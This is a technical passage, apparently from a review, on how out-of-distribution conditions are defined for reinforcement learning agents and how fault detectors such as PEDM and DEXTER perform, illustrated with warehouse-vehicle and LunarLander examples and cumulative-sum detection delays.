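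Prashant and colleagues reach this verdict because their $T_t$ is the empirical transition function, which the agent experienced in training, rather than the true function of the training environment. Suppose the wheels slip in a cell on one pass in ten, and the vehicle crossed that cell only three times in training. The chance of no slip in three passes is $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent. If that happens, the empirical slip probability is zero. The true probability is still 0.1 after deployment, so $T_t$ and $T_d$ differ although the floor has not changed. They would not differ if $T_t$ were the true training function. An aisle the vehicle never visited has no empirical estimate to compare.

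All three descriptions fit the same facts, so this is a dispute about words. It also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a vehicle with a frozen policy needs some reason to enter an aisle it never entered in training. It may enter by a rare chance, because its policy changed after the trainers collected the data, or because it starts work at a new dock beside the aisle. In the last case, Wibowo and colleagues would also report a shift, but in the initial-state distribution, not in the aisle.

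Whether agents do worse in such states is an empirical question. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, first give a theoretical reason to explore them. Any state that can be reached from a reachable state is itself reachable, so an agent that starts in the reachable set stays in it. A policy that is optimal throughout that set is therefore optimal in any test that starts there.

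They then trained agents from 40 starting states in a grid of four rooms. One group of tests changed only the agent's position and direction, so every test state was reachable from training. A second group also moved the doorways, which made every test state unreachable. The agents trained for 500,000 steps, and the experimenters varied how long random exploration lasted, from the first 50,000 steps to the whole run. Agents that explored longer scored about the same in training but better in both groups of tests.

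The result for reachable states is hard to interpret, because an agent that explores more is more likely to have visited the test states during training. The tests on unreachable states do not have this problem. More exploration helped there too, so reachability does not seem to mark a sharp limit to what an agent can learn from its training. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the gain to better internal representations.

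A detector that works for missing experience may not work for changed dynamics. Prashant and colleagues tested a dropout version of the uncertainty detector by Sedlmeier and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 0.755 and 0.877 on rarely visited states in the four tasks, and between 0.376 and 0.669 on environments with altered physical constants. The tests of rare states also had random outcomes mixed in, but the gap is large enough to be a practical reason to report results for the two cases separately, even if both are called OOD.

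### Changes that make no difference to the policy

The repainted floor is outside by the component definition because the same position now produces a different image. Under the convention of Wibowo and colleagues, this would again count as a change in the initial-state distribution, but the floor would still be outside. By the competence definition, the floor is inside. If the policy chooses the same actions whatever the colour, and the paint does not change the grip, every trip has the same probability as before, so the failure rate and the average return are also the same.

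Under Haider and colleagues' definition, neither the paint nor the smeared camera is OOD, because neither changes the transition function. Nasvytis and colleagues would count the smeared camera as OOD, as would Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro. Both sides accept that the images have changed and the floor has not, so this disagreement is also about what "OOD" means.

A detector normally has only the vehicle's readings, which complicates the visited-state definition. If the detector compares images with earlier images, both the smear and the paint are new, and the two "inside" verdicts in that column become "outside". Anyone who applies the definition has to say whether it refers to states or observations.

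The claim that the policy ignores the colour can easily be wrong. In the simulated robot-hand tasks that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, VRL3 never succeeded under even the easier set of new colours, although it succeeded 61 per cent of the time under the easier change of camera position, which looks like a more disruptive change. PIE-G still succeeded 65 per cent of the time under the easier colours. New colours are therefore a shift for both agents by the component definition, but by the competence definition they could be a shift for one agent and not the other. Before repainting the floor, an operator can check a vehicle by changing the floor colour in recorded images and comparing the actions that the policy chooses.

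### A new goal

Moving the delivery point changes the reward for arriving at two cells, so the reward mechanism differs. The floor and the sensors stay the same, so there is no difference under the transition criterion. Prashant and colleagues exclude the case more explicitly. They first allow the reward function to differ in environment-based OOD, but their mathematical definition assumes that each state has the same reward in training and deployment.

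The vehicle will still fail. Its inputs are identical to those in training, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities and drives to the old delivery point. Neither more training on the old task nor a better detector of states or transitions would help.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about tests of agents that face new environments without further training. If the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every version of the task. The survey catalogues 55 environments suitable for such tests. The initial state can vary in 42 of them and the reward in 20, but the reward never varies alone. This may partly explain why definitions of OOD pay so little attention to changes in reward.

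Whether the transitions stay the same also depends on how the model represents the end of an episode. Many simulators end an episode when the vehicle reaches its goal, and this is often represented as a transition to a final state. Arriving at the old delivery point no longer ends the episode, so under this model the transitions have changed and the transition criterion classifies the case as "outside". It classifies the case as "inside" if the model treats the end of an episode as separate from the dynamics.

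If the operator does tell the vehicle the new coordinates, the goal becomes part of its input. The question is then whether the new coordinates are close enough to those it trained on. The same question arises for floors, loads and layouts whenever training covers more than one environment.

### Training on several environments

The standard model for this situation is the contextual Markov decision process (CMDP). Kirk and colleagues define it as

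$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)).$$

Each episode draws its context $c$, such as a friction value, a shelf layout or a goal, from a distribution $p(c)$ over the set of contexts $C$. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$, where $s'$ is an underlying state, such as a position, from the set $S'$. The starting states, the transitions $T$, the rewards $R$ and the observation function $\phi$ can all depend on the context. Unlike the contexts of Müller and colleagues, the context stays fixed for a whole episode, so a spill mid-trip fits the model only if the underlying state includes the water.

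A designer chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. Suppose the vehicle trained on floors with friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. There are three criteria for deciding whether another floor is inside the training domain.

| Criterion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of trained values, {0.4, 0.8} | Inside | Outside | Outside |
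| Range between them, 0.4 to 0.8 | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Distribution from which the trainers drew both values, uniform from 0.2 to 1.0 | Inside | Inside | Inside |

Kirk and colleagues call a test within the training range interpolation and a test beyond it extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same terms and notes that a test can interpolate in one dimension and extrapolate in another. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) is closer to the first row, because it describes performance in contexts near a single training context as out-of-distribution generalisation. When training uses only one value, even a slightly different floor is outside the training range.

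The third row assumes that the trainers know the distribution they drew from. If they have only the two values, 0.4 and 0.8, and fit a distribution to them, the answer depends on the shape they choose. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 makes 0.6 the most typical floor, although the vehicle never trained on it. A distribution with two narrow peaks at 0.4 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, makes 0.6 about 1,500 times less likely than 0.4.

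When two factors vary, it can be unclear whether a test lies between the training contexts. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. They call a test combinatorial interpolation if it combines values that the agent has met separately, and their examples are friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 or 0.9. But they also define the term by the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training contexts. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The two examples add up to 1.0 and 1.4, so both are extrapolation by the hull definition.

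A warehouse vehicle may have trained with heavy loads on a rough floor and light loads on a slippery one. A heavy load on the slippery floor is the most dangerous combination, but it counts as interpolation if the designer checks only whether each value appeared in training.

Kirk and colleagues note that when a factor has no order, the hull contains only the values sampled in training. If the vehicle trained on red and blue floors, a purple floor is outside the hull when the designer records colours by name, but lies between red and blue when the designer records them as amounts of red, green and blue. The number that a program uses to generate a random layout is an even worse guide to similarity, since layout 150 need not resemble layout 149 or 151.

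These are all choices of definition, but Kirk and colleagues also make a testable claim. They expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest kind of test and extrapolation to be harder, and they see no reason why standard methods would get entirely unseen values right. This is a sensible general expectation, but it is not guaranteed to hold for any one task. They point out that one could design a CMDP in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them.

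Interpolation can produce larger errors than extrapolation, as a braking example shows. A vehicle at speed $v$ on a floor with friction $\mu$ needs a distance of $v^2 / (2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 m/s this is 51.0 cm for a friction of 0.4 and 25.5 cm for 0.8. Suppose the vehicle is given the friction and has learned both distances exactly. It interpolates linearly between them and uses the nearest trained value outside that range. At 0.6 it starts braking 38.2 cm from the dock but needs only 34.0 cm, so it stops 4.2 cm short. At 0.9 it starts braking 25.5 cm away and needs 22.7 cm, so it stops 2.8 cm short. If it must stop within 3 cm of the dock, it fails at 0.6, which is inside its training range, and succeeds at 0.9, which is outside.

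## Whether an agent's own data can show that it has left its training domain

The verdicts on the six warehouse cases depended on knowing exactly what had changed. A deployed vehicle has only its camera images, position readings and commands, and perhaps a log of the same data from training. Its operator may want to use these to find out whether anything has changed, what has changed, and whether the new conditions lie outside the training domain.

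### Change, cause and training domain

A detector needs recordings of normal behaviour, preferably from the same policy, to detect a change. For example, if the recordings show a vehicle stopping 0.5 m after braking and it now takes 1 m, something has changed.

A polished floor, a heavy load or a faulty position sensor could each explain the longer distance. To identify the cause, the operator needs another measurement, such as the weight of the load or a reading from a second sensor.

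Even when the cause of a change is known, the operator needs a record of the training conditions and a rule for what counts as inside them to tell whether the vehicle has left its training domain. Suppose it trained on floors with friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8, but met only the 0.8 floor in its first month of work. If the friction then falls to 0.4, a detector fitted to that month's data will correctly report a change, and an engineer may correctly trace it to the floor, but the vehicle has trained on such floors. Conversely, if someone polished the floor before the first delivery, putting it outside the training conditions, the vehicle has been outside its training domain from the start, and there is no change after deployment to detect.

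Most detectors only test whether new data differ from a sample of normal runs, and that sample can be much smaller than the agent's training data. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues trained the lander's policy for 210,000 steps but fitted the detectors to at most 15,000 steps (30 episodes of up to 500 steps each), flown by the finished policy. This sample leaves out the clumsy flights from early in training, so a lander that begins to tumble could set off an alarm in a state it met many times while learning.

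### Changes that leave no trace

Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which two changes cancel out in the agent's observations. At first, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera is mirrored, so it still sees itself on the left with probability 0.7.

| Real side | Side shown by the camera | Probability before | Probability after |
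|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |

The camera shows "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so even a million recorded starting images would not reveal the change. Only someone who also knew the agent's real position could see that every row of the table is different.

The change may become visible when the agent moves. Suppose there are only two places, and the command to drive right does nothing if the agent is already on the right. Before the change, an agent that saw "left" and drove right then saw "right". After the change, an agent that sees "left" is really on the right, so the command does nothing and it still sees "left". One such step contradicts what it learned in training.

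But if someone also crosses the steering cables, each command moves the agent the opposite way. The agent sees "left", drives right and sees "right", exactly as in training. Every sequence of images and commands has the same probability as before, so no detector that uses only images and commands can find the change, however long it runs. Yet the agent takes each delivery to the wrong side of the building, which a scanner at the delivery point would reveal on the first trip.

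An oil spill in an aisle that the policy never uses also does not show up in the vehicle's data. If the policy instead takes that aisle on one trip in 500, the first evidence arrives after 500 trips on average, and the trip that provides it may end in a crash. An operator who wants to know sooner has to inspect the aisle or send a vehicle there under supervision.

A detector that doesn't receive rewards can't detect changes in them, as with the new delivery goal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* confirmed this by changing only the rewards in recorded runs. The scores of the detectors it compared stayed exactly the same because none of them used rewards. For a separate detector that did use rewards, AUROC rose from 0.51 for the smallest change to 0.96 for the largest.

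### Faults that look alike

Other changes are hard to tell apart in the agent's data. Suppose the vehicle is parked at the 12 m mark and its position reading changes to 12.1 m. Either the sensor is noisy or something has nudged the vehicle, and a single reading can't show which.

A sequence of readings can distinguish sensor error from real movement. If a vehicle is stationary at 12 m and its sensor errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the readings stay scattered around 12 m. If the vehicle instead receives independent nudges of the same size, they add up, and after 100 steps it is typically about 1 m from where it started ($0.1 \times \sqrt{100}$). Error and movement are harder to distinguish once the vehicle is driving, because its policy reacts to false readings. If the sensor reads 12.1 m when the vehicle is at 12 m, and the vehicle reverses to compensate, the sensor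 error has caused a real displacement.

A detector can also respond to a fault without identifying it. Density estimation did this when sticking controls carried the lander into unusual states. The log recorded the engine command the policy had chosen, not the one the lander carried out. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating the detection as a diagnosis of the engine fault. A strong wind might push the lander into similar states.

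### How long the evidence takes to build up

On the worn patch, where the wheels normally slip on one pass in ten, a single slip says little about whether the floor has changed. An engineer who wants to know whether the slip probability has risen to 0.3 has to combine many passes. A cumulative sum can do this by comparing how probable each outcome is under the new and old conditions:

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t)}\right)$$

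Here $x_t$ records whether the vehicle slipped on pass $t$. A slip adds $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ to the sum, and a pass without a slip subtracts 0.25. The sum cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of passes without a slip would delay a later alarm. The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With this threshold, false alarms are at least 1,000 passes apart on average if nothing has changed.

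On the unchanged floor, the sum tends to fall by about 0.12 per pass and stays near zero. If the slip probability really is 0.3, it rises on average by

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.154.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing the threshold by this divergence gives an expected delay of about 45 passes. If the slip probability rises only to 0.12, and the test is designed for that change, each pass adds about 0.0021 nats and the delay is about 3,300 passes. For a vehicle that crosses the patch 20 times a day, these delays are just over two days and about five and a half months.

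The calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the experiments. It assumes that slips are independent, that the engineer knows both probabilities, and that the change is sudden and permanent. It ignores the floor at zero, which shortens the delay slightly, and the tendency of the last slip to carry the sum past the threshold, which lengthens it. Using one threshold for both tests makes the comparison somewhat unfair. False alarms in the test for 0.12 would be hundreds of times rarer than the guarantee requires, so an engineer could lower its threshold and detect the change sooner. Detecting a rise to 0.12 would still take much longer than detecting a rise to 0.3.

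The test also depends on guessing the size of the change. If the engineer designs it for a slip probability of 0.3 and the true probability becomes 0.12, the sum falls by about 0.09 per pass on average, and any alarm would be mostly luck. The sum rises on average only if the true probability exceeds about 0.19. For unforeseen changes, the engineer has no $p_{\text{new}}$ to put in the formula, so detectors usually add up excess anomaly scores instead. This works only if the change raises those scores.

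### Errors that persist

On early benchmarks, such as those by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro and by Danesh and Fern, detectors had little need to combine evidence over time. Danesh and Fern's detector used history, through a recurrent network that predicted several future states, but PEDM, which scores each transition separately, did about as well on their benchmark.

Nasvytis and colleagues argued that such tests mostly used changes that were constant or noise that was independent from one step to the next, unlike persistent faults such as dust on a lens. They generated persistent noise with an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on earlier ones:

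$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how strongly the error persists. With $\phi = 0.95$, the value in the paper's illustrations, two successive errors have the same sign about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent noise. The sequence can therefore be unusual even when each error in it is ordinary. In a second version, $Y_t$ depends on $Y_{t-2}$ instead, so neighbouring errors are independent and only errors an even number of steps apart are correlated.

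They used this noise in three kinds of test:

- In ARTS, the agent receives only the noise, and there is no task.
- In ARNO, the noise is added to the agent's observations after each transition, which makes it a sensory anomaly.
- In ARNS, the noise is added to the state before each transition and so affects where the agent goes next, which makes it a semantic anomaly.

In ARNO and ARNS, the agents were trained with independent noise. Its light, medium and strong levels reduced their reward by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent compared with training without noise. At a random point in each test episode, the noise became correlated. The detectors therefore had to identify a change in the pattern of existing noise, which is harder than detecting new noise.

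### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues expected one-step detectors to fail, because an ordinary error still looks ordinary if the previous nine had the same sign. Their own detector, DEXTER, examines ten steps at a time:

1. For each state variable, it takes the last ten values.
2. It computes a large set of statistics from them, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between values several steps apart.
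3. An isolation forest scores these statistics. This method splits the data at random points and treats a case as anomalous if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest.
4. The final score is the average over all state variables.

For example, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, a single random cut between 1 and 50 has a 46/49 (94 per cent) chance of isolating 50.

DEXTER+C adds a cumulative sum of each score minus the normal average. Its threshold is meant to cause a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal episodes. But the published procedure sets that threshold using sums that can fall below zero, while the detector itself resets negative sums to zero, so its sums reach higher peaks. If normal scores varied independently around their average over a long episode, the false-alarm rate would be about 2 per cent.

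Nasvytis and colleagues added the same kind of cumulative sum to PEDM and called the result PEDM+C. The table averages their published results over noise levels and types of correlation. If a detector never raised an alarm, they counted the full episode of about 200 steps as the detection time.

| Test | Task | AUROC, DEXTER | AUROC, PEDM | Steps, DEXTER+C | Steps, PEDM+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
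| ARTS | None | 0.86 | 0.51 | 24 | 200 |
| ARNO | CartPole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 17 | 146 |
| ARNO | Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 20 | 165 |
| ARNO | Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 79 | 109 |
| ARNS | CartPole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 26 | 58 |
| ARNS | Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 136 | 197 |

PEDM was close to chance in most settings, and adding up its scores over time rarely helped much. A cumulative sum cannot recover a pattern that the individual scores do not contain. The main exception was one-step correlation in Reacher's observations, where PEDM's performance was between 0.81 and 0.87.

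The abstract's claim that DEXTER "can reliably identify anomalies" is true of CartPole and Acrobot but not of Reacher. With one-step correlated noise in Reacher's states, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, and DEXTER+C's detection time was 194 to 199 steps, which means it usually raised no alarm.

The AUROC figures also slightly overstate every detector's performance. Nasvytis and colleagues reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.55 would both appear as 0.55. An operator would have to choose a direction before knowing whether a fault will raise or lower the detector's score. PEDM was therefore probably even closer to chance than the table shows.

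The correlated and independent noise may not have had equal variance. Nasvytis and colleagues say that only the correlation changed, not the magnitude, but their formulas do not guarantee this. If $\varepsilon_t$ has the same variance in both cases, the variance of the correlated noise eventually reaches $1/(1-\phi^2)$ times that of the independent noise, or about ten times for $\phi = 0.95$. The paper describes no rescaling to prevent this. If the variance did grow, DEXTER may have detected larger errors as well as more persistent ones.

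One result suggests that the variance did not increase tenfold, at least in Reacher. When the correlation was between every second value, neighbouring errors were independent, so such an increase should have made one-step predictions much worse. But PEDM's AUROC for noisy observations was only 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance.

On the older disturbances from Haider and colleagues, the two detectors had opposite strengths. PEDM+C detected severe changes in CartPole within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C needed at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both, since a vehicle can encounter both a sudden skid and a speck of dirt moving slowly on its lens.

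### Simpler statistics and a wider set of faults

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extracting DEXTER's many statistics took 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, which may be too slow for a fast control loop. DEEDEE, a detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, needs much less computation and relies partly on the mean of each episode.

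Averaging an agent's errors over an episode could help to detect persistent errors, such as those caused by dust on a lens, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Over 200 steps, the mean of independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the errors have the same variance but a one-step correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.42. An episode mean of 0.5 would then be common with dust on the lens and almost impossible without it. However, the episode mean is available only when the episode is over.

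OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, covers a wider set of faults in LunarLander. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step episode. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and its average delay before the first alarm. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm. "Window statistics" is a simpler detector related to DEXTER that summarises the last few states using, for example, their means and spreads.

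| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Abrupt shift in all readings | Density estimation | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
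| Sticking controls | Density estimation | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The pattern largely follows from what each detector measures. Density estimation detects unusual states, window statistics detect unusual patterns over a few steps, and PEDM detects actions with unusual results. Old readings are normal by the first two measures and stand out only when compared with the current command, since a lander that has just fired its engine should not appear to move as it did several steps earlier.

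Detection depends on the size of the fault as well as its kind. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement was 15 per cent larger than normal, and 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

The cumulative-sum detector had an average AUROC of 0.495 over the nine faults, and it was not the best detector even for the gradual change, which should suit it. This is probably because a lander's height and speed change steadily during a normal descent, so a detector that adds up deviations from the average state also adds up those that occur in ordinary flight. Few measurements of a moving agent have a constant normal rate like that of the slips on the worn patch.

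### False detections and late alarms

Normal changes over an episode can also make a poor detector look good. One of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench measured how quickly nearby trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores after the fault with scores from earlier in the same episode, but 0.539 when they compared them with scores from normal runs at the same time step. Even in runs without a fault, its scores separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812, so they mostly tracked how much of the episode had passed.

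Nasvytis and colleagues also compared earlier and later steps of the same episode, so this problem could have affected their tests. DEXTER's results on the older disturbances give some reason to suspect that it did. A detector that responds to a disturbance should score higher on severe ones, but DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor disturbances and only between 0.55 and 0.73 on the severe ones. However, DEXTER's scores showed no such drift in six other environments in the later 15-detector comparison, so the cause is unclear.

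A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee an early alarm. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but the longest average delay, 272 of a possible 334 steps. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, and few abnormal scores exceeded it until late in the episode. Similarly, when Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors with an extra force pushing the robot arm in Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, yet PEDM+C almost never raised an alarm.

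*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* set PEDM's threshold lower, so that about 5 per cent of normal steps exceeded it, and PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps. The faults and tasks also differed, but the lower threshold probably explains much of the improvement. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps would take about 20 steps on average to raise its first, so the short delay is less impressive than it looks. DEXTER took 46.4 steps at nearly the same false-alarm rate, presumably because its alarms came in clusters.

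In the same comparison, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.905, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.898 for ordinary window statistics. The comparison included independent noise but not correlated noise, so these results do not contradict those of Nasvytis and colleagues. They suggest, however, that DEXTER's large advantage was specific to the kind of fault for which its designers had built the test.

### Faults that nobody planned for

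All of these experiments tested detectors on faults that the researchers had chosen. An operator mainly needs to detect faults that nobody has thought of, and it is doubtful whether such experiments can show that a detector will do so.

The false-alarm rate is easier to establish than the detection rate because it requires only normal runs. A detection rate holds only for the faults tested. Even if a detector caught all nine kinds of fault in a test, and those were a random sample of all the kinds it would ever meet, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of kinds it misses would be 28 per cent. In practice the sample is not random, because researchers choose faults that they can imagine, simulate and control.

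The last condition can remove the hardest cases. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* considered nine kinds of fault in six environments and kept only those whose effect could be adjusted over five distinct levels. This selection was made before the detectors were run, so the severities could not be chosen to favour the paper's own method. The main results use only the four kinds of fault that qualified in all six environments. They leave out delayed readings and changes tied to one action, the two hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench, each of which failed to qualify in four environments. The high average scores are therefore little evidence of how well the method detects faults of that difficulty.

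The paper recommends testing detectors on families of faults that their designers have not seen, because designers can tune later detectors to a public set of faults. Two detectors have already had something close to such a test, and both did worst on faults that other researchers had chosen. PEDM did well on the sensor faults and severe physical changes that Haider and colleagues tested it on, but it was near chance on most of the persistent noise that Nasvytis and colleagues added. DEXTER did well on much of that noise, but in 15 further combinations of fault and environment in the later comparison, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 (with delayed readings in LunarLander) to 0.89.

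This is good evidence that success on familiar faults does not carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones. Testing on held-out families of faults would give a less biased estimate, but people invent those faults too, and the results are informative only to the extent that the real surprises resemble them.

One way to reduce the dependence on guessing is to have the detector respond to unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, since an unforeseen fault may make the agent's movements easier to predict. In a version of Breakout, the 2026 paper tested a score based on the difference between its forward and backward models. An alarm for high values had an AUROC of 0.491, an alarm for low values had 0.548, and an alarm for large departures from normal in either direction had 0.922.

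An operator can detect more kinds of change by combining detectors that measure different things, such as density estimation for strange places, PEDM for strange results and DEXTER for strange patterns over time. But each detector adds false alarms. If three detectors each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal trips, up to 3 per cent of normal trips will have one. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the operator has to raise the thresholds and miss more faults. The combination would still miss the mirrored camera with the crossed steering cables, because the images and commands are the same as in training.
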